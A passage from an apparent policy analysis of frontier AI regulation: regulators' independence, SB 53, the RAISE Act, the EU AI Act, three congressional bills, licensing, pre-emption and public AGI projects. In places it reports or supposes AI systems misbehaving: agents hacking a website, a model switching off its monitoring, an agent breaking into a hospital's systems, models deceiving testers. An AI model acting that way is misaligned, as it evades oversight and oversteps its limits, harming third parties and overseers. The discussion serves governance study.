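These cases suggest five questions to ask about any AI regulator. Does its mandate put safety first? Can it pay for enough experts without depending on the industry's goodwill? Can politicians dismiss its leaders for an unwelcome decision? Does it have a legal right to information? Does it have halt power, the legal authority to delay or stop a model? The table applies these questions to some of the bodies that oversee AI, with the NRC for comparison.

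| Body | Mandate | Funding | Appointment | Information | Halt power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Nuclear safety, without needless limits | Mostly fees that companies must pay | President nominates, Senate confirms | Can inspect plants and demand records | Yes |
| US AI testing centre | Test models and help industry | About $10 million a year | Executive branch | Voluntary | None |
| US National Security Agency | National security, including AI cyber capabilities | Federal budget | President nominates, Senate confirms | Voluntary for AI models | None over releases |
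| UK AI Security Institute | Test models and study risks | Government budget | Government department | Voluntary | None |
| California's attorney general | Enforce state law | State budget | Voters | Can subpoena records | Only through a court |

None of the four bodies that oversee AI can stop a release on its own authority. California's attorney general is the most independent from the national government, but the office also handles matters ranging from consumer fraud to charities and employs few people who could assess a frontier model. The British institute has more technical staff, but it belongs to a department that also tries to attract AI companies. In February 2025, that department signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services.

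A regulator funded by company fees can be strong if the law makes those fees compulsory, as it does for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because a company that dislikes a decision cannot stop paying.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, whose mission was to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

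The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out CAISI's new mission. It would test American and foreign models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It would also be the industry's main point of contact in the government, help companies write voluntary standards, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

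FedScoop concluded that CAISI's main role was more or less the same as before, and the testing did continue. But the new mission gives staff a reason to hesitate before reporting that an American model is dangerous, because the report would help foreign governments justify the kind of rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose. Staff could still publish the finding, and Lutnick's statement does not tell them to hide anything.

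CAISI's place in government has the same strengths and weaknesses. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is respected for careful measurement and mostly writes voluntary standards. Companies may share more information with scientists who cannot punish them. But the institute belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business, and several bills in Congress would put a new AI regulator there too.

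In April 2026, the administration hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). By November the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the head of its parent institute was running it temporarily. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

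Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, since a president who pays attention to the centre can expand it or suppress its findings.

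The White House has also given some of the work to intelligence officials. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Developers who take part may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had finished the framework without disclosing the document, what it would measure or when companies would start using it.

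The National Security Agency has no duty to promote AI companies, so it avoids the Commerce Department's conflict of interest. But its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments while officials still make the final decision.

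Secrecy makes sense for a test that would show attackers which methods work, but less sense for a general judgment about whether a model is safe. The government already publishes crash-test results for cars, and Congress could require the AI centre to publish a summary of every test, with the dangerous details removed. Congress could also give the centre's director a fixed term, so that an administration could not quickly replace someone whose results it disliked.

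## Laws and regulators for frontier AI

The US government's AI testing centre can examine a frontier model only if the developer agrees, but a law could make examination compulsory. The table lists the main powers a legislature can create, roughly from weakest to strongest. Liability is listed last because it applies only after somebody has been hurt.

| Power | What the developer must do | What the state can do if it refuses |
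|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety framework and basic facts about each new model | Fine it |
| Incident reporting | Tell an agency about serious failures by a deadline | Fine it |
| Required evaluation | Let outsiders test its models or audit its safeguards | Fine it, or order a test |
| Prior approval | Wait for permission before releasing a model | Punish the release, or ask a court to stop it |
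| Halt | Stop developing, using or offering a model when ordered | Fine it daily, or prosecute |
| Liability | Pay the people its models harm | Seize its assets to pay them |

Regulators can keep a model off the market by refusing prior approval or by ordering a halt. If a regulator is short of staff, its backlog delays the launch of a model that needs approval, but lets the launch go ahead when officials must first find a reason to stop it.

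### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

After California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That shift led to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union had already written rules for general-purpose models into its AI Act, and in 2025 it added a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply.

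| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Much the same | All general-purpose models; safety duties mainly above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they file | Safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use | Similar documents, plus a registration statement | Technical documents; under the code, a safety framework and a report on each model |
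| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who reads the filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
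| Power to halt a model | None | None | Yes |

The operations in the second row are the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Their number is a rough measure of a model's size and cost.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but no official has to approve it. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, though they do not have to hire any. The attorney general can seek penalties if a developer breaches its framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

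The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model did not require those safeguards. The attorney general later investigated OpenAI, but this has not led to any known penalty under SB 53. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a standard that the company itself wrote and can change.

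SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that company officials learned of this weeks before the public did and "kept it under wraps". Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. The EU's code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, might have.

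Federal drafters have tried to close this gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June 2026 draft did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable. This approach would give officials warnings they could act on, but also more false alarms.

SB 53's revenue threshold creates a different gap. A laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing until it had built AGI would be exempt from most of the law, however much it spent on training. It might also have less outside contact than any other developer.

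New York's legislature passed a stronger RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that clause away before signing, and the final text closely follows California's SB 53. New York's law still improves on SB 53 in one respect, because it has a new office specifically to oversee AI developers, while California's reports go to an agency that mainly prepares for wildfires, floods and earthquakes.

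The EU has the strongest powers of the three. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Developers do not need approval before launching a model, but those that sign the code agree to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

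The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, and it is not known to have fined any since. Its power to order a recall is also untested. A recall would keep a model from European customers, but it probably could not stop a company in San Francisco from using the model internally.

### How much a fine hurts

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. The largest fine for a single violation of SB 53 equals about 40 minutes of that revenue, and the largest for a repeat violation of the RAISE Act equals about two hours. The EU's maximum of 3% would be about $390 million, or 11 days of revenue. OpenAI has grown a great deal since, so the American fines are now an even smaller share of its revenue.

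A prosecutor can count several violations in one case, and bad publicity may cost a company more than the fine. But in the earlier example, a company gained $10 billion by releasing a model a month early. None of these fines would cancel that gain for OpenAI. A fine of 3% of revenue would cancel it for Alphabet, whose 2025 revenue was about $400 billion, because the fine would be $12 billion.

Lawmakers can enforce orders with criminal penalties as well as fines. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, set fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order and made willful violations a crime, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. At the maximum rate, one violation lasting 30 days would bring a $300 million fine. A company expecting to make $10 billion might well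 pay that, but a chief executive sentenced to prison would have to serve the sentence personally.

### Three proposals in Congress

No American federal law yet requires a developer to have a frontier model tested. By early December 2026 there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff of California has introduced the MONITOR Act. Two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

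| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department | New one in the Commerce Department |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet federal safety standards |
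| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This matters for AI agents because a developer can otherwise argue that it neither intended nor could have foreseen what the agent did. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that another House Democrat circulated a separate draft in October to make it easier to sue AI developers. The July FRONTIER Act relied on fines instead of compensation for victims.

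The bills would be slow to take full effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act gave the regulator 180 days to write the main rules and large developers at least a year to publish a compliant safety framework.

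All three proposals put the regulator in the department that promotes American business, which creates a conflict of interest. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a Senate bill, before Congress since September 2025, that would have the Energy Department run a testing programme instead. That department runs the national laboratories that look after nuclear weapons, so it has experience with classified tests and does not depend on AI companies' success.

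### How a federal halt order would work

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The threshold was much the same as in SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). A provisional order lasted 45 days and a final order lasted 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then challenge the order in a federal court in Washington.

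These are sensible protections against an official who wants to punish a company for political reasons. However, the word "imminent" makes the power harder to use against the dangers that safety researchers worry about most. If tests showed that a model sometimes hides what it is doing, and that its successors will probably be better at hiding it, the risk would be serious, but no official could honestly say when the disaster would happen. The same section also gave federal officials their only means of restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

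For less urgent risks, the bill relied on the independent verification organisations. Every developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years had to hire one. The organisation had to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, and it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe. This arrangement resembles the market in private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and it has the same weakness, which is that each developer chooses its own verifier.

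The standard that verifiers had to apply was also permissive. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deemed risk reduction adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The early release described above carried an expected loss of $20 billion. A model that a billion people use might easily be worth more than $20 a year to each of them, so it would pass. Cost-benefit analysis is a normal way to regulate, but few people would board an aircraft on those terms, and most of the people exposed to this risk could not opt out of it.

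### Following a model through the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three proposals. Suppose Congress passes it and the president signs it in March 2027, so that most of its rules apply from September 2028. The next month, a developer finishes training a model that can carry out research projects by itself.

The developer may already have broken a rule. The draft lets the federal testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the inputs to development, which could include computing power. It can also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. We assume here that the model is within those limits.

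Government evaluators inside the company test the model before the company's own engineers can use it. They find that it switches off its monitoring software in three of 1,000 trials, while the federal standard allows none. The company has to fix the problem before using the model. It might object that the trials were unrealistic, and the sponsors promise "due process", so the dispute could go to a hearing. If the company uses the model anyway, it faces civil penalties, and the Commerce Secretary can also block the model's release.

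The developer retrains the model, which passes and goes on sale in January 2029. In March, a customer's AI agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's computers to get data for a task. The hospital can claim compensation from the developer, although neither the developer nor the customer wanted the break-in.

At OpenAI or Anthropic today, company executives would make every decision in this story before the break-in, unless their boards or OpenAI's safety committee intervened. But the outcome still depends on particular officials. A Commerce Secretary who thinks safety rules hold back American companies might never block anything. If the developer had finished the model in October 2027, the Secretary would have had little more than the emergency power. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman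 Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes this power as a means of stopping models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Three failures in 1,000 trials might not have met that standard.

### Should developers need permission?

The MONITOR Act would set the strictest rules on releases by requiring approval for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A White House task force has already given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

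Prior approval moves the decision from people who gain from a launch to officials who do not. It also means a cautious company loses less ground to its competitors, since they have to wait as well. In the racing model, a rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of taking precautions, at least among the developers the law can reach.

The best-known success of prior approval is the American decision on thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries gave to pregnant women for nausea. In 1960 its American distributor applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, thought the safety data were poor and repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which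 affected about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some caused by tablets the distributor had given to more than 1,000 doctors for trials while it waited for approval.

Kelsey could refuse to approve thalidomide because the company had not shown it to be safe. An official who could only order a halt would have had to show that the drug was dangerous before the evidence existed. But the 17 cases happened because the drug reached patients before approval, and an AI developer can similarly use an unapproved model inside the company or share it with selected partners. OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face. A licensing law should therefore cover internal deployment, as the SAFE AI Act's tests would.

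Critics of licensing worry that it would protect the biggest companies from competition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, and companies rarely ask for regulation that they expect to hurt them more than their rivals. An application that cost $5 million would barely affect OpenAI but might force a start-up to give up. Requiring licences only above a high spending threshold would remove most of this problem, because a company that can spend $1 billion on developing AI can afford $5 million for an application.

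Training methods keep getting more efficient, so in a few years a model as capable as today's best will need less computing power and could fall below a high threshold. The July FRONTIER Act let the regulator raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover a small, dangerous model.

A second objection is that the government lacks the expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this objection to a licensing-style proposal from OpenAI, arguing that a required check before release is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with every frontier model. The paper adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

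The agency would not need a large staff. If five developers each released six models a year, and every review took as much work as METR's November assessment of Anthropic, it would need about 18 full-time evaluators. Allowing for appeals, management and unexpected work, a team of 50 would probably be enough. Recruiting them at government salaries would be harder. A discussion draft in June 2026 authorised $100 million a year for federal AI oversight and allowed higher pay for technical experts. The July FRONTIER Act left out both provisions, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out.

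Developers might also move abroad. For ordinary products, regulators can address this well by applying their rules to everything sold in their market, wherever the company is based. The EU does this, and OpenAI and Anthropic still sell there. This approach works less well when a developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone can download them from a foreign website and no order can recall those copies. That is a reason to require domestic developers to get approval before publishing weights. National licensing offers little protection against weights published by foreign developers without an international agreement.

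The case for prior approval is strong for the few most capable models, whose failures might be irreversible, and weak for everything else. Congress could limit delay by giving the regulator a deadline. But a missed deadline should not mean automatic approval, as it did for drugs under the 60-day rule that Kelsey had to work around and that Congress abolished in 1962. The regulator could instead have to state publicly why it missed the deadline and what evidence it still needs.

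### Federal law against state law

Much of the debate in Washington has been about whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how senators then rewrote the ban so that states would have to comply to get federal broadband money. In July the full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

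In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted a compromise called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

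The case for pre-emption is that 50 sets of state rules would be expensive to follow and might contradict each other. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports supporters' view that one national standard would help innovation. Another argument is democratic, since California's legislators now in effect set rules for companies whose models people use in every state.

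So far, though, the patchwork is small. New York's law largely copies California's, and a company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline for incident reports. The burden would be much heavier if a dozen states each required their own tests before a release, but none of the three state laws requires such tests.

Critics of pre-emption object that Congress might replace working laws with weak ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax.

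Steinhauser's test is fair, and it allows for pre-emption in principle. A federal law with mandatory testing and a real halt power would protect people better than SB 53, which has neither. Keeping state laws would still have some value, because an administration that dislikes the federal law can decline to enforce it, while a state attorney general answers to different voters.

By July the sponsors had narrowed the clause. Their FRONTIER Act barred states only from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reports for frontier AI. The Foundation for American Innovation thought the bill unusually promising and noted that it generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. But its summary named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. In September a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged senators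 not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. It also asked for binding standards written by the government and mandatory, independent audits.

None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. This is a change from six months ago, and it may have lost some Republican support. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy, the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, praises it for leaving Utah and other states room to set their own safeguards.

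The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will control the next one. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes several plans they could choose from, including a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

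### What the companies lobby for

AI companies want different laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and favours light, uniform national rules. The fund chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

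That record made a leak in October more damaging. Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and the company confirmed it was genuine. The bill would let a judge in Washington halt a model only if there was an imminent threat of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act set a similar threshold, but it allowed the Commerce Secretary to stop the model before defending the order in court. Waiting days for a judge to hear the case could allow a dangerous model to be released before it is halted.

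Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A law can have this effect when it names one narrow ground for stopping a model and thereby rules out broader ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

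The draft supports the MisAnthropic Statement's accusation that Anthropic lobbies to weaken safety bills. A more generous reading is that the company offered Republicans a halt power they might vote for. Both could be true. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a law letting an official suspend its main product without first going to a judge would have been a significant risk to disclose to investors.

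Legislators need to hear from the companies, which know better than anyone how their models work and which tests are practical. They can do this in public hearings and leave the drafting to their own staff. The two federal proposals whose text developers would probably find hardest to accept came from members of Congress who openly asked safety experts for comments before they finished writing.

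## Public ownership and publicly run AGI projects

Each time a regulator stops a private developer, the developer's owners stand to lose money. Governments could change that by owning the developer themselves, either by nationalising an existing company or by building a laboratory of their own, alone or with other countries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that he knew of no government running a frontier AI project.

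Nationalisation would be expensive because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Buying Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and OpenAI at $852 billion would cost about a third of what the federal government spends in a year. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

### The pressures that would remain

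Public ownership would correct part of the incentive problem. In the earlier worked example, the company gained by releasing a model early because it could not lose more than it was worth. A government that acted as a single careful owner would have good reason to wait, because it loses much of what its citizens lose. But the officials running a public project would have budgets to defend, promises to keep and foreign rivals to fear, and much of the harm from a mistake could fall on people in other countries.

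NASA, a public agency with no stockholders, was still under pressure to fly often when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. It had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent, cheap flights, and it was aiming for 24 a year after managing nine in 1985. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying because cold weather could stiffen the rubber seals. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers, who had a valuable contract to protect, overruled their engineers. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died.

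Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch. In 1983 Soviet specialists found that inserting the control rods in one type of reactor could briefly raise its power instead of lowering it. The operators at Chernobyl, which had reactors of that type, did not know how dangerous this effect was, and it contributed to the explosion there in 1986.

Rivalry between states can also outlast its original cause. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear that Germany would build them first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was far from having a bomb. The work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

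### Five designs

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. Others propose modelling an AGI project on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built the first global satellite network. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, adapts the Intelsat model. Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly funded nonprofit laboratories in a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*. Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal would leave AGI to private companies but encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them.

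| Design | Owner | Who pays | Who decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Its taxpayers | Its leader and officials | Whoever that government chooses |
| CERN for AI | Member states jointly | Members, roughly by national income | A council with one vote per state | Members, through shared results |
| Intelsat for AGI | States and private investors | Buyers of equity | A board of states, with 52% of votes for the US | Investors, plus 10% of the equity for cooperating countries |
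| Nonprofit network | Independent nonprofits in several countries | Mainly governments | Each laboratory's board, under shared rules | The public |
| Open Global Investment | Private and public stockholders worldwide | Investors | Directors, within limits set by the host government | Stockholders, and governments through taxes |

### A national project

Merging the American developers would leave fewer teams in the race, which in the racing model usually makes a disaster less likely. But other governments might respond by starting their own projects, which would raise the number of teams again.

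A single project would also lose the benefits of competition. Users would have no alternative, and there might be no independent laboratory advanced enough to notice a flaw in the project's main method for controlling its models. Creating the project would probably also cause some delay, since many researchers at private companies might refuse to work for a government. For comparison, the Manhattan Project took about three years from the army's takeover to the first test.

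Bostrom's case against nationalisation is mainly about power. A project owned by the United States would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the designs using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.96 for an American national project, even if every American had an equal say in it, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership.

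That comparison treats a share and a vote as the same kind of influence. But a person with no savings has no more say in a listed company than in a foreign government's laboratory, and a national project could share its benefits abroad by treaty. Bostrom replies that charities and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) could buy shares for people too poor to buy their own. His design would not require them to do so, however.

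His argument about power inside the country is stronger. AGI could automate policing, propaganda and much of an army's work, so a leader who controlled it would need the cooperation of far fewer people. When a company builds AGI and a government regulates it, each can obstruct the other. In a national project, the same leader might command both the builders and the inspectors. Voters can remove a president, unlike a chief executive, but that protects them only if they know what the president is doing, and only a handful of members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project.

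### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy would make accidents and abuses of power more likely. A company or government close to AGI might keep its best systems to itself to avoid alerting rivals. Only a small group would then know what the models could do. If the models showed signs of pursuing the wrong goals, a few busy researchers in that group would have to interpret the evidence without help from the rest of the field. The same group and its leaders would command AI workers that nobody else had, and the public could not object to their plans because it would not know about them.

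Defenders of secrecy can answer that openness helps rivals catch up. The racing model gives them some support, because teams in the model often take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities. A government also has good reason to hide details that would help somebody build a weapon.

These replies justify hiding model weights and training methods better than they justify hiding the risks. A project could keep its weights secret while publishing what its models can do, what goals it trains them to pursue and why it believes they are safe. Foreign rivals would learn something from this, but they may find out anyway. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies told the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb years before it was finished, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Harry Truman, as Bostrom notes, learned of the project only after Franklin Roosevelt's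 death made him president.

### A joint laboratory or a network of nonprofits

CERN shows that countries can share expensive research without one of them taking over. Each member state has one vote on its council. Its founding convention bars work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available.

An AGI laboratory would have to drop that last rule, because terrorists could use a published model as easily as scientists could. Bostrom doubts that such a laboratory could keep secrets if its staff came from many countries and some of the staff had diplomatic protections. The laboratory might also be slow and short of money. CERN took about eight years to go from first proposal to first accelerator. Its annual budget is below $2 billion, while Anthropic raised more than 40 times as much in one stock offering.

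The CERN model suits safety research much better. Countries could publish better tests and safeguards without giving away a dangerous model, and every developer would benefit from them. A CERN-style laboratory would still need access to frontier models, by law or by agreement with the companies.

Bengio's network would spread the work across several laboratories, partly so that no single mistake or takeover could ruin everything. He wants the laboratories to develop defences against dangerous AI and to stay independent of both companies and governments. A network would preserve competition and limit concentrated power better than a single laboratory, but it would give thieves more targets. It also depends on reliable public money, which OpenAI lacked when it turned to investors. Bengio's own nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million in donations, which would fund frontier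 AI development only very briefly.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's project would have nine founding countries. The US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access, trade in AI products and some equity.

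With 52% of the votes, the US could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the models, whether to release their weights and whether to deploy them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

Suppose the US wants to deploy a model, but Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK think it is unsafe. Only five of the nine founders are in favour, one short of the six required, so the model is not deployed. Now suppose the US wants to keep training a model that has started to deceive its testers. Training is not among Forethought's examples of major decisions, so the US alone might be able to approve it by simple majority. Adding training and internal use to the list would close this gap.

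To further protect the other founders from the US, half of the project's data centres would be outside the US, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches in all the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require the consent of two thirds of the founders. Dividing the weights would probably protect the other founders better than the kill switches, because the US could send soldiers to disconnect the switches on its own soil. But this would not work if the US had kept a secret copy of the weights.

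Commercial interests would remain in Forethought's proposed project, because members would earn returns on their equity and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would develop the models under contract. The project might not slow AI down either. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to gain a lead that the project could later use to pause. A developer with a monopoly would find it much easier to pause than Anthropic did, but the project would not have a monopoly if China stayed out and kept building.

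Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for how quickly an international project can be set up. Eleven countries signed the first agreements in August 1964, with the US holding about 61%, and the organisation had a satellite in orbit by the following April. They left the permanent terms until later, as Forethought would for an AGI project. But the Soviet Union set up a competing network, Intersputnik. Two satellite networks can coexist safely, but a second AGI project would restart the race that the first was meant to end.

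Forethought prefers this plan only tentatively. It worries that the project could concentrate power or make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies, and it acknowledges that the plan is far outside the current political mainstream. The main reason to work out the details now is that a frightening breakthrough might suddenly make governments want such a project, with little time to design it.

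### Safety features for a centralised project

A project with no competitors would need strong internal checks. One common proposal is a board that can give the project's managers binding orders, including orders to stop training. Another is a separate team that monitors risk and reports to the board, so managers cannot filter its findings.

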